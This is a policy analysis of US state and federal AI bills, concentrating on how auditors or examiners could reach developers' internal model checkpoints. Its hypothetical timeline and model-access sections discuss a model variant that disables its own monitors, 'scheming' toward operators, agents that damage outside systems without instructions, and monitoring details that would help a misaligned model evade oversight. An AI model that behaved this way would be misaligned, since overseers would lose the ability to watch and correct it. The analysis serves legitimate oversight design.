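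The act gives the auditor no express right to interview employees, who are not "materials" in any ordinary sense, though an auditor could hardly assess the authority of senior staff without talking to them. The act also amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith, regardless of whom the employee tells. An engineer who told the auditor that a team had skipped a promised review of Checkpoint A would appear to be protected, even if the engineer did not work on safety. SB 53's whistleblower protection might not cover the same engineer.

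### Passing the audit with an untested model

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it verifies that a developer follows its own framework, without evaluating a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. An independent assessment of the model would evaluate both. The law firm Akerman compares the act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge it.

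A developer could pass the audit without anyone having tested one of its internal models. Suppose the developer commits in its framework to have a committee review existing risk assessments before staff use a new model extensively, and to run new tests if the committee expects the model to be substantially more capable than the last one tested. In August the committee reads the June results for Checkpoint B, decides that Variant C is not substantially more capable and records its reasons, so nobody tests C.

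The auditor confirms that the committee met before staff started using C, that it had the authority to say no, and that it considered the documents the framework lists. The developer has substantially complied. If the further training had made C better at disabling its monitors, the audit could easily miss it. An assessor with access to C could have tested for this by giving it tasks on which disabling its monitors would help and watching what it did.

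The audit would still catch some problems. If C's training records showed a large jump in capability that the committee had ignored, a good auditor would question whether the developer had applied its own test. A framework that left out internal use would fail, because the act requires it to cover the subject. A vague framework is harder to fault. NYU Stern's center gives the example of a company that says it "may" consult outside experts, which no auditor could find it had violated. The audit clause that California removed from SB 53 would have required the auditor to identify passages too unclear to check. The Illinois act has no such requirement, and its auditors recommend ways to comply better with the rules, not stronger commitments.

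### No protection from lawsuits

Unlike SB 3444, which offers immunity, SB 315 gives developers no immunity, defense or presumption for complying. Like SB 53, the act leaves existing rights intact, so the companies harmed in April and October keep their negligence claims even if every audit is favorable.

Victims cannot sue over a violation of SB 315 itself, but they could use a published audit report as evidence of carelessness, and a developer could use a favorable report in its defense. In a California lawsuit, SB 813's evidence rule could apply to an Illinois audit that followed an "identified" standard.

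Like SB 53, the act offers relief from regulation by letting developers follow a designated federal standard instead. SB 53's clause covers only incident reporting, but the Illinois clause can cover other duties too, if the federal rules on catastrophic risk and independent audits are also equivalent. Oversight of internal models could weaken if the emergency agency accepted a federal audit that examined only released models. The agency would have good grounds to refuse, because the federal rules must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act, which expressly covers internal use.

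### Support and opposition

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI said it wanted a national standard that focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. Both companies were already publishing safety frameworks, so the audit would cost them less than it would a competitor without one. Requests from Anthropic, the emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape the May amendments.

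Other supporters argued that developers mostly assess their own work. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a positive development but a low baseline. He said even the companies building these models seemed unable to reliably predict or control them, and worried that modest standards might become the long-term norm.

Opponents focused on the shortage of auditors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told Pritzker in *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no recognized certification, licensing or oversight existed for AI auditors, and that the audits risked becoming "process for process's sake". It wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia is doing. The Consumer Technology Association made a similar point in its letter to Edly-Allen. NetChoice went further in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois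 SB 315* (2026), calling compliance impossible because the bill requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards that nobody has written for frontier model safety.

Developers have until 2028 to find auditors, and the legal requirement gives firms a reason to enter the market. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, told Capitol News Illinois that specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. The accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, which is most of what the act requires of auditors. The audits assess compliance with section 10, so NetChoice is wrong that the bill contains no standard for what they should assess. NetChoice also criticized a ban on models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of risks to children, but the enacted law contains neither.

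The lack of detailed standards is a problem for internal models because a developer may have dozens of checkpoints in use, and no accepted standard specifies how many an auditor should examine or how to choose them. NYU Stern's center suggests that the emergency agency issue nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The agency could use it to advise auditors to start with a complete list of the models that staff and agents used during the year.

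Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. The $500 million threshold addresses most of this concern for now, but Kudon expects more companies to cross it as the industry grows. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, warned that the bill could force companies to share sensitive systems with auditors without clear standards, according to AI Directory. If companies did have to share those systems, auditors would have more access to models than most of the act's wording suggests.

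### The worked timeline and the annual delay

The act requires a developer to retain an auditor "annually" but does not specify what period an audit covers or when it must be finished. Suppose the auditor examines each calendar year after it ends and delivers its report at the end of March, and the developer publishes the redacted copy a month later.

| Event | Duty at the time | Wait until the audit is public |
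|---|---|---|
| February, staff start to use Checkpoint A | Follow the framework | About 14 months |
| April, first harm | Usually no incident report | About 12 months |
| July, release of Checkpoint B | Publish a transparency report | About 9 months |
| August, staff start to use Variant C | Follow the framework | About 8 months |
| October, second harm | Usually no incident report | About 6 months |

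The state could receive the internal-use summaries sooner, since they are due every three months by default, but no auditor will have checked them by then. A developer could hire an auditor to work throughout the year, though the act doesn't require it. A federal draft bill would require audits twice a year, which would shorten the longest waits.

Fourteen months is long enough that the developer would probably have replaced Checkpoint A before an auditor examined it. The audit could still show that the developer had skipped a review in February, and the prospect of that finding might deter the developer from skipping it. But the audit could not prevent the April damage, and the act does not require the auditor to tell the victim whose agent was responsible.

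The delay also weakens any right to query a checkpoint. Developers must keep for years the unredacted audit report and any information they redact from published documents, but the act does not require them to keep the models. If the developer had deleted Checkpoint A in the fall, the auditor would have only records to work from.

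## Federal bills and agreements: relief in return for testing and audits

Illinois's SB 315 lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of some state rules, but Congress has yet to enact one. Members have proposed several bills since June 2025, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. One bill would grant developers immunity from certain lawsuits, another would let them release a model only if they cooperated with federal testing, and the most detailed would free them from state AI safety laws. Developers have also made voluntary agreements with the federal government.

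### The RISE Act: immunity for errors in professional work

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act (U.S. Senate, *RISE Act of 2025*, 2025) in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone with a license or similar authorization and a duty of care to clients, such as a doctor or lawyer. The immunity would apply to AI products of any size, but not if the developer acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct.

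To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before "deployment". The model card describes the product's training data, test results and limitations. The model specification includes hidden system prompts and any guiding document used in training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It must also warn professionals about known failures and update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new failure.

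The immunity would not cover either harm in the worked timeline. Nobody was using the April or October agent to serve a client, and most software engineers have no professional license. A model without outside users could qualify only in unusual cases, such as when one of the developer's own lawyers relies on Checkpoint A to advise the company and the advice harms an outsider. The lawyer is a learned professional, the company is arguably the client, and the immunity is not limited to claims by clients.

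Even then, the developer would have to publish a model card for a model it might prefer to keep secret. The bill does not define "deployment", so the developer could argue that the documents were not due until a later release. But a court would have good reason to ask whether the documents were public when the lawyer used the model, because the bill justifies the immunity partly by the professional's need for clear information.

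Lummis said in a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), that the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". That is accurate, and the bill creates almost no immunity for internal use. It also gives nobody a right to examine a model. The American Institute of Physics tracks science legislation, and its page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

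### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: testing as a condition of release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing program run by the Department of Energy. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines "deploy" as "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" such a system "outside the custody of the developer", which excludes use by the developer's own staff.

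A covered developer must take part in the program whether or not it deploys its system. A company becomes a covered developer by designing, producing, owning or substantially modifying a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and even "taking steps to initiate a training run" is enough. It must give the department the materials it needs, which may include code, training data and the model's weights. In the timeline, the duty to participate would begin before staff started using Checkpoint A in February. The department could also request the weights of Variant C, a power that none of the state laws gives an official.

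However, the department might not know what to request, because the bill does not require developers to announce new checkpoints. The bill also does not specify when testing must take place or what counts as participating. The tests would be relevant to internal use because they would check for loss of control and for "scheming", meaning attempts by a system to deceive the people who run it.

A developer must cooperate before it deploys a system, but the system does not have to pass any test. The developer wants to sell Checkpoint B, so it has a strong reason to cooperate over that model. The right to deploy Variant C has no value to the developer, so the only pressure to cooperate is the fine of at least $1 million a day. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, which is most of a year's revenue for a company just above SB 53's threshold, but the largest developers could afford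 it.

Unlike SB 53, the bill's definition of "deploy" makes no exception for outside evaluators, so giving a group like METR access to an unreleased model could count as deployment. This would not matter to a developer complying with the program.

The bill grants no immunity and does not preempt state law, so victims would keep their claims. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed it as proposed in February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

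### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a much broader proposal on June 4, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, invited comments before the bill's formal introduction. The draft runs to 269 pages, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and also covers subjects such as education and layoffs. Its provisions on frontier models closely follow the California, New York and Illinois laws. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

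On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited the incident as something that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

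The table compares the bill with the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Unlike California's SB 813, both texts would require some developers to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
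| What the published framework must cover about internal use | Deciding whether to use a model internally, and managing the catastrophic risk of doing so | Deciding whether to use a model internally |
| Reports to the government on risk from internal use | A confidential channel for reports | A summary every three months, unless the government agrees to another schedule |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
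| Effect on state law | Displaces some laws for three years | Displaces some laws with no end date |

#### Models used only by staff

Both texts define frontier models and "deploy" much as SB 53 does, so they cover all three versions in the timeline but do not count use by staff as deployment. This exclusion mainly affects transparency reports. The FRONTIER Act expressly applies the IVO's work to catastrophic risks from a developer's "internal use of frontier models" as well as from release. Neither text defines internal use, but they do not limit the framework to "extensive" use as the state laws partly do.

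The money thresholds leave a bigger gap. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would need an IVO under the June draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, its three-year total of $1.8 billion would be too low to require one. It would need only an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, and only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer that sold almost nothing could spend $20 billion on models that only its staff used and need neither an IVO nor an auditor, because even the lower tier requires more than $50 million in revenue over three years.

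#### Does the access right include the model?

Under the June draft, IVOs would receive timely access to unredacted materials and other information reasonably necessary for their work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act lists "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" without mentioning models.

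A developer could argue that the omission was deliberate. The bill's section on state law refers to requirements for access to "an AI model, model weights, training data", so the drafters could name models explicitly when they wanted to. Another provision refers to a developer's "model, system, or operations", which suggests that a system differs from a model. An IVO has a good answer to the first point, which is that the state-law list ends with "or other technical materials", so the drafters apparently regarded models and weights as kinds of material.

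The IVO's duties also favor the broader reading. Its plan must specify the benchmarks it will use, and it must issue a new report within seven days if "emergent model capabilities" lead it to conclude that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. It can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. An IVO could hardly do this work responsibly from documents alone. The bill therefore probably gives it a right to query an internal checkpoint when its assessment requires that, though it would rarely need its own copy of the weights.

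The developer could dispute whether the IVO needed access to a particular checkpoint. But the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, which goes to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time. Under SB 315, by contrast, the Illinois attorney general might never learn that a developer had refused access.

The IVO's standard is less clear. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill does not specify whose benefits count. A developer could claim that Variant C will speed up medical research by years, a claim that an IVO would have trouble testing. The main benefit might be the developer's lead over its competitors, while outsiders would bear much of the risk.

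#### The timeline under the FRONTIER Act

If the developer is large enough to need an IVO, the IVO must report at least every six months, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If each report covers events up to the day the IVO submits it, the public would learn about the February start of internal use within about seven months, compared with 14 months under the assumptions used for SB 315.

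The developer would probably have to report the April harm within 72 hours, but would not have to tell the victim. The bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It does not define the phrase, but an agent that damages a stranger's systems without instructions should qualify. The government could then order an extra assessment in April, well before the June tests of Checkpoint B.

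The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations in writing within 14 days, but the bill does not directly require it to carry them out. Commerce Department regulations could add that duty. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who may suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

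An order also covers any model made by fine-tuning the one it names, unless the secretary decides otherwise. An order against Checkpoint B in July would therefore stop the developer from using Variant C in August, even if no official had heard of C. This solves a problem in the 2025 versions of SB 813, where the treatment of a modified model depended on a private certifier's plan. But the power is limited to catastrophes, and the damage in April would not justify using it.

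### Preemption as a form of relief

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Unlike a safe harbor, which protects a developer from liability, preemption frees it from duties under state law. A developer covered by SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 has to track different deadlines, filings, fees and penalties, so a single federal law would be cheaper to follow. Preemption would also prevent states from adopting stricter laws later, which may be worth more to developers than the savings.

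Both texts would preempt state law for every developer, even one with a highly critical IVO report. Congress could instead have made this relief depend on a current, favorable report, which would have given developers a reason to cooperate beyond avoiding fines.

#### What the June draft would displace

The draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize" by turning their main requirements into national standards. State attorneys general could still enforce those standards. The draft would preserve common-law claims, including product liability, and state rules on what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

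Internal use does not fit this division well. When staff use Checkpoint A to write code for a product, they are not developing A, but the company has not deployed it either. It is therefore unclear whether a state law on internal use would be blocked or preserved. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar point about state laws that regulate development and deployment together.

The relief would last three years from enactment. The section establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would license the IVOs, would also expire after three years. Developers would have a year before they needed their first IVO, so CAISI would have about two years to oversee assessments unless Congress renewed the section.

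#### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might exempt state laws already in force, or it might cover any duty that federal law does not impose. The second reading fits the sponsors' aim of a "uniform national standard", but a state defending SB 315 would certainly argue for the first.

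If the second reading is right, there could be a period when no one could enforce either state or federal rules on frameworks and audits. The preemption section has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, and very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first license.

States might have some room to regulate internal use. The bill's emergency powers apply to "development, deployment, or internal use", but its list of subjects that states may not regulate mostly refers to development, training, evaluation and release. States may also regulate the use of AI by "users" if they impose no duties on developers concerning those four activities. A state could argue that a developer whose staff use Checkpoint A is a user. States have a weaker argument for requiring audits, because the list includes any outside audits of a developer's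 practices for managing catastrophic risk, without limiting them to a stage of the model's life. The bill would also expressly bar states from requiring developers to give auditors access to a model or its weights.

General laws would survive, so the companies harmed in April and October could still sue for negligence. California's AB 316, which prevents a defendant from blaming the AI, would probably survive too, since it concerns none of the three areas. State whistleblower rules should survive for the same reason, which matters because the FRONTIER Act omits the June draft's whistleblower protections.

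The FRONTIER Act gives immunity from lawsuits only to the IVO. People could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if its willful misconduct injured them or killed a member of their family. The June draft would make IVOs immune from claims for loss from a model they had audited, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Immunity may attract firms to a risky new business, but it also gives them less reason to scrutinize an internal model that nobody else can examine.

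The bill would also protect developers by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's proposal and the voluntary arrangements

According to the California Assembly committee's staff, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for compulsory evaluation would give evaluators access to a developer's "most capable models". This wording resolves the question that the FRONTIER Act leaves open, because it refers to the models themselves.

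In the timeline, they would probably cover Checkpoint A or B before the July release, and Variant C in August if further training had made it more capable than B. But if the developer had only removed B's safeguards, C would be more dangerous without being more capable, and the developer could argue that access to B was enough. The 2026 test incidents involved models with reduced safeguards, which suggests that this gap matters.

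#### Testing agreements with CAISI

Voluntary federal testing has mostly been tied to release. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their public release. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a June 2026 executive order set up another voluntary program, in which certain developers share models with the government before public release so it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks.

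These arrangements fit Checkpoint B. They could also cover Checkpoint A if the developer offered it early enough. A promise of access before release does not clearly include a model the developer will never release, but a developer could still choose to show the government Variant C.

The June draft would have given developers a reason to do so. Information that a company provided to CAISI for its testing and research could not be made public without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. This is a fairly direct exchange of relief for testing. However, if a test showed that Variant C was dangerous, regulators might be unable to act on the result. The draft also let CAISI refer matters arising from IVO audits for enforcement, so a court might have to decide where the protection ended. The FRONTIER Act does not contain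 this protection.

No federal statute requires a developer to sign a testing agreement or stay in one. If a developer withdrew, CAISI would lose access to its future models and could not force the developer to restore it. Illinois's SB 3444 would have given developers more reason to stay, because a federal agreement was one way to qualify for immunity under the bill.

#### The White House accord

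On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

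These commitments apply to a company rather than to a release, so an audit of internal controls could cover the permissions and monitoring of agents that run on Checkpoint A or Variant C. But the company could limit the audit to its products unless the standards or its contract with the auditor address unreleased models.

The accord gives developers no immunity and does not displace state law. Its main benefits are political, since visible cooperation may make Congress less likely to impose stricter rules. A company that withdrew would lose some of that goodwill, and its customers might ask why. If it kept advertising an audit it had abandoned, it could also violate SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Withdrawing openly would break the company's promise but would not violate any statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer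 that dismissed its IVO without hiring another could be fined up to $1 million for each day it went without one.

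## Statutory language that would give overseers access to internal checkpoints

The table compares the main laws and bills by which models they cover, what triggers a duty or benefit, which harms any protection covers, and what an overseer may examine.

| Text | Models | Trigger | Harms the protection covers | What an overseer may examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 versions | AI models of any size | Certificate in force at the time of injury | Personal injury and property damage | What the developer agrees to show |
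| SB 813 as enacted | AI systems and models of any size | Developer's decision to hire an auditor | Any harm, but an audit is only evidence | What the developer agrees to show |
| SB 3444 | Over 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing | Release, with exceptions | Catastrophes, unless intentional or reckless | Nothing, unless the developer chooses a federal agreement |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Training, assessment of internal use, or deployment | None | Published documents, summaries, incident reports |
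| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Frontier models with a final training run over $100 million | Internal use or release | None | Safety protocol, almost unredacted |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53, with a link to New York | As in SB 53 | None | As in SB 53, plus a disclosure statement |
| SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a yearly audit | None | "Materials", which may sometimes include queries |
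| RISE Act | AI products of any size | Publication of documents before deployment | Errors in professional work for clients | Nothing |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10^26 operations | Steps toward a training run | None | Code, training data and weights, on request |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models, with IVOs only for the largest developers | Development, internal use or release | None for developers | Records, staff and systems, probably including queries |

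None of the texts that offer developers protection gives anyone a firm right to examine their models; the strongest examination powers are in other texts. SB 3444 comes closest to providing both, because developers can qualify for its immunity through a federal testing agreement, but they can also qualify without one.

A statute could combine protection and access in seven sections. The sample wording below is not taken from any bill. It assumes that a developer enrolls voluntarily for two years and cannot refuse access to individual models during that time.

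### What each level of access can detect

How much access a statute should require depends on what the examiner needs to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), distinguishes four levels of assurance and gives very rough cost estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
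|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several checkpoints for a few weeks or months, with some filters off | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of partial access to model internals, logs, computing records and staff | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
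| 3 | Years of full access to all models, with authority to look anywhere | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable immediately and the second achievable by the middle of the year, with investment. They considered the third and fourth not yet feasible. A statute written now can therefore realistically aim for the second level. This would greatly improve oversight of internal use, because an auditor at the first level tests the models the developer presents and might never learn that Variant C in the worked timeline exists. A developer could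 still hide a training run at the second level, so the statute also needs a register of models and a penalty for leaving one out.

The levels also differ in how much of the model an examiner can see. With "black-box" access, the examiner sees only the model's answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, and "white-box" access includes the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the defense think tank RUSI, points out that black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs and that their choice of inputs can bias the results.

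Access to the systems around a model can matter as much as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the timeline, the same monitoring might cover both Checkpoint A and Variant C, so one such examination could help in overseeing both.

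### Which models the statute covers, and from when

The definition should be broad enough that the developer cannot take a model outside it by renaming or modifying it.

> Section 1. "Covered model" means a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, counting all later training. It includes every checkpoint, every variant with reduced safeguards, and every smaller model that the developer trained to imitate a covered model, whether or not anyone outside the developer uses it.

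The New York State Assembly's text of the amended RAISE Act already counts later training but has no express rule for checkpoints. The reference to variants matters because a developer can turn one assessed system into several that then change separately, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes.

A training run can produce many checkpoints, most of which stay in storage. Section 1 imposes no duties on its own. The duties would begin when a developer uses a checkpoint, so it would not have to give overseers access to one it had only saved.

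> Section 2. An enrolled developer shall register a covered model with the examiner before the earliest of the following:
> (a) staff or agents use the model for any purpose other than training or testing it;
> (b) the model runs with tools that let it act on computer systems, including in a test;
> (c) the computing used to run the model passes a limit the agency sets;
> (d) the model outscores every model the examiner has examined by a margin the agency sets.
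> The registration shall include a fingerprint of the weights, the model's permissions, and its differences from the last model examined. One registration may cover all checkpoints from a training run until the developer uses one of them for a purpose other than training or testing it.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares three kinds of trigger. One based on what a model does, like (a), fits the risk well but is hard for a regulator to check. A compute threshold is easier to verify but may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A trigger based on measured capability tracks changes in the model, but developers can game the tests. Using all three makes each weakness less serious.

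The computing limit in (c) would stop a developer from describing months of ordinary work as testing. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text) it processes, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time needs about 10^12 operations per token. It would reach a limit of 10^22 operations after 10 billion tokens. A thousand agents that each processed a million tokens a day would get there in ten days, and 10,000 agents in one day, even if only five researchers were running them. The same calculation can't be done for SB 53, which uses the word "extensively" instead of a number.

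Clause (b) is included because of the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI was testing its agents and could have denied that it was using them. A narrower clause would spare developers some paperwork during training, when models often practice with tools, but joint registration of checkpoints is meant to keep that paperwork small.

Released models can also need a new registration. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts a released model as a case of internal use if staff have a version with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. Under section 2, the developer would have to register such a version of Checkpoint B, even though customers were already using B.

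### The right to examine

> Section 3. (a) For any registered model, the examiner may:
> (1) query the model and give it tasks, with the tools and permissions that staff and agents have;
> (2) do the same with the model's safeguards removed;
> (3) fine-tune a copy and study its internal workings, after stating in writing a question that the examiner cannot answer by querying the model;
> (4) read logs, test results, training and computing records, and incident files;
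> (5) interview staff and contractors in private.
> (b) The examiner shall work on the developer's systems and shall not remove any weights. The developer shall not watch the examiner's tests, except to prevent theft.
> (c) The developer shall give access within three business days of a request, or within 24 hours if the model has caused harm outside the developer. Access shall last at least 20 business days.
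> (d) The developer shall keep every registered checkpoint that it has used, in a form the examiner can run, for one year after its last use.
> (e) The agency shall choose the examiner from a list of licensed organizations and pay it from a fund that all enrolled developers pay into.

Each item in (a) helps with a different problem. Tasks with real permissions would show whether Variant C tries to disable its monitors when that helps it finish a job. Tests without safeguards show how bad the outcome could be if the safeguards failed. Developers already run such tests. Delaney and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards in a trial of how much it helped people with virology.

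Fine-tuning helps an examiner find abilities that ordinary questions miss, including those a model is deliberately hiding. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI as a company that has already allowed outsiders to fine-tune on their own data. It recommends fine-tuning access, control over how the model chooses its words, and more time to test models with large jumps in capability.

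Examiners need logs and interviews to learn what testing the model cannot show. An examiner who finds that C can disable a monitor still has to read the logs to learn whether it ever did. Interviews can reveal whether the committee that approved C followed its written procedure, but SB 315 gives auditors no express right to conduct them.

Paragraph (d) would have changed METR's investigation of OpenAI, because METR could not run the main model involved. A developer could still encrypt a dangerous model and lock out its own researchers if it could restore the model for the examiner. Storing the checkpoints is not a serious burden. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints would need about 200 terabytes.

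#### Theft and trade secrets

The most serious objection to access is that it creates new ways to steal a model. Hurel and colleagues list dangers besides direct theft of the weights, including stolen passwords, accidental leaks, attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers, and access that continues after an evaluation ends. They conclude that deeper access allows more rigorous evaluation but increases the security risk, and they recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

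Section 3 follows that advice by keeping the weights on the developer's systems and requiring a written reason for the deepest access. Special hardware could eventually keep the developer's secrets from the examiner and the examiner's tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside production. For now, examiners would mostly have to work on site.

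Some risk would remain, because each examiner would be another person with inside access. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) argues that the industry's security is probably insufficient against governments and other sophisticated attackers. That is a reason to limit the number of examiners, but also to let a few of them test the defenses.

Trade secrets are easier to protect. When companies merge, they often have a "clean team" study confidential information and keep its members out of commercial decisions. A statute could apply the same rule to examiners and bar them from working for a competitor for a period afterward. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal includes a workable limit on publication. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would prohibit evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture,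 cost or size, but otherwise generally leave them free to publish their concerns.

Publishing accurate information can still do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that news that one company is moving much of its computing power to internal work could push competitors to speed up. Details of how a developer monitors its agents could help a misaligned model evade the monitoring. The examiner should therefore give those details to the state in confidence and publish only its conclusions.

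#### Delay and the shortage of examiners

Twenty business days is a long time in AI research, but the EU's code of practice already sets it as the minimum for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators longer.

Under Section 3, staff could start using Checkpoint A on the day they registered it, but the developer would have no protection from lawsuits until the examination was over. A mandatory waiting period, like the one Anthropic's chief executive has suggested, would be safer in the first weeks, but it would slow research on harmless models and make companies less likely to volunteer.

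The shortage of examiners is harder to solve. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years. A single developer might use that many checkpoints in a year. Even limited examinations of 30 checkpoints, at $300,000 to $600,000 each, would cost $9 million to $18 million. The examiner would have to choose among them. Delaney and colleagues suggest that risk reports can generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model, and the same priority would suit examinations.

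Assigning examiners to developers would also prevent a developer from replacing an examiner whose conclusions it disliked. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They would let specialist groups work together under a lead auditor, which would help when no single organization knows enough about both biology and computer security.

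#### Limits on inspection without a warrant

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the employer objected. They could get one without evidence of a violation, for example by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

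In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court applied a looser rule to closely regulated industries. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it noted that it had recognized only four such industries, including liquor sales and firearms dealing, and declined to add hotels. AI development has a much shorter history of regulation, so a court would probably not add it either. *Patel* also requires that a business normally be able to challenge a demand for its records before a neutral decision-maker, without first facing a penalty for refusing.

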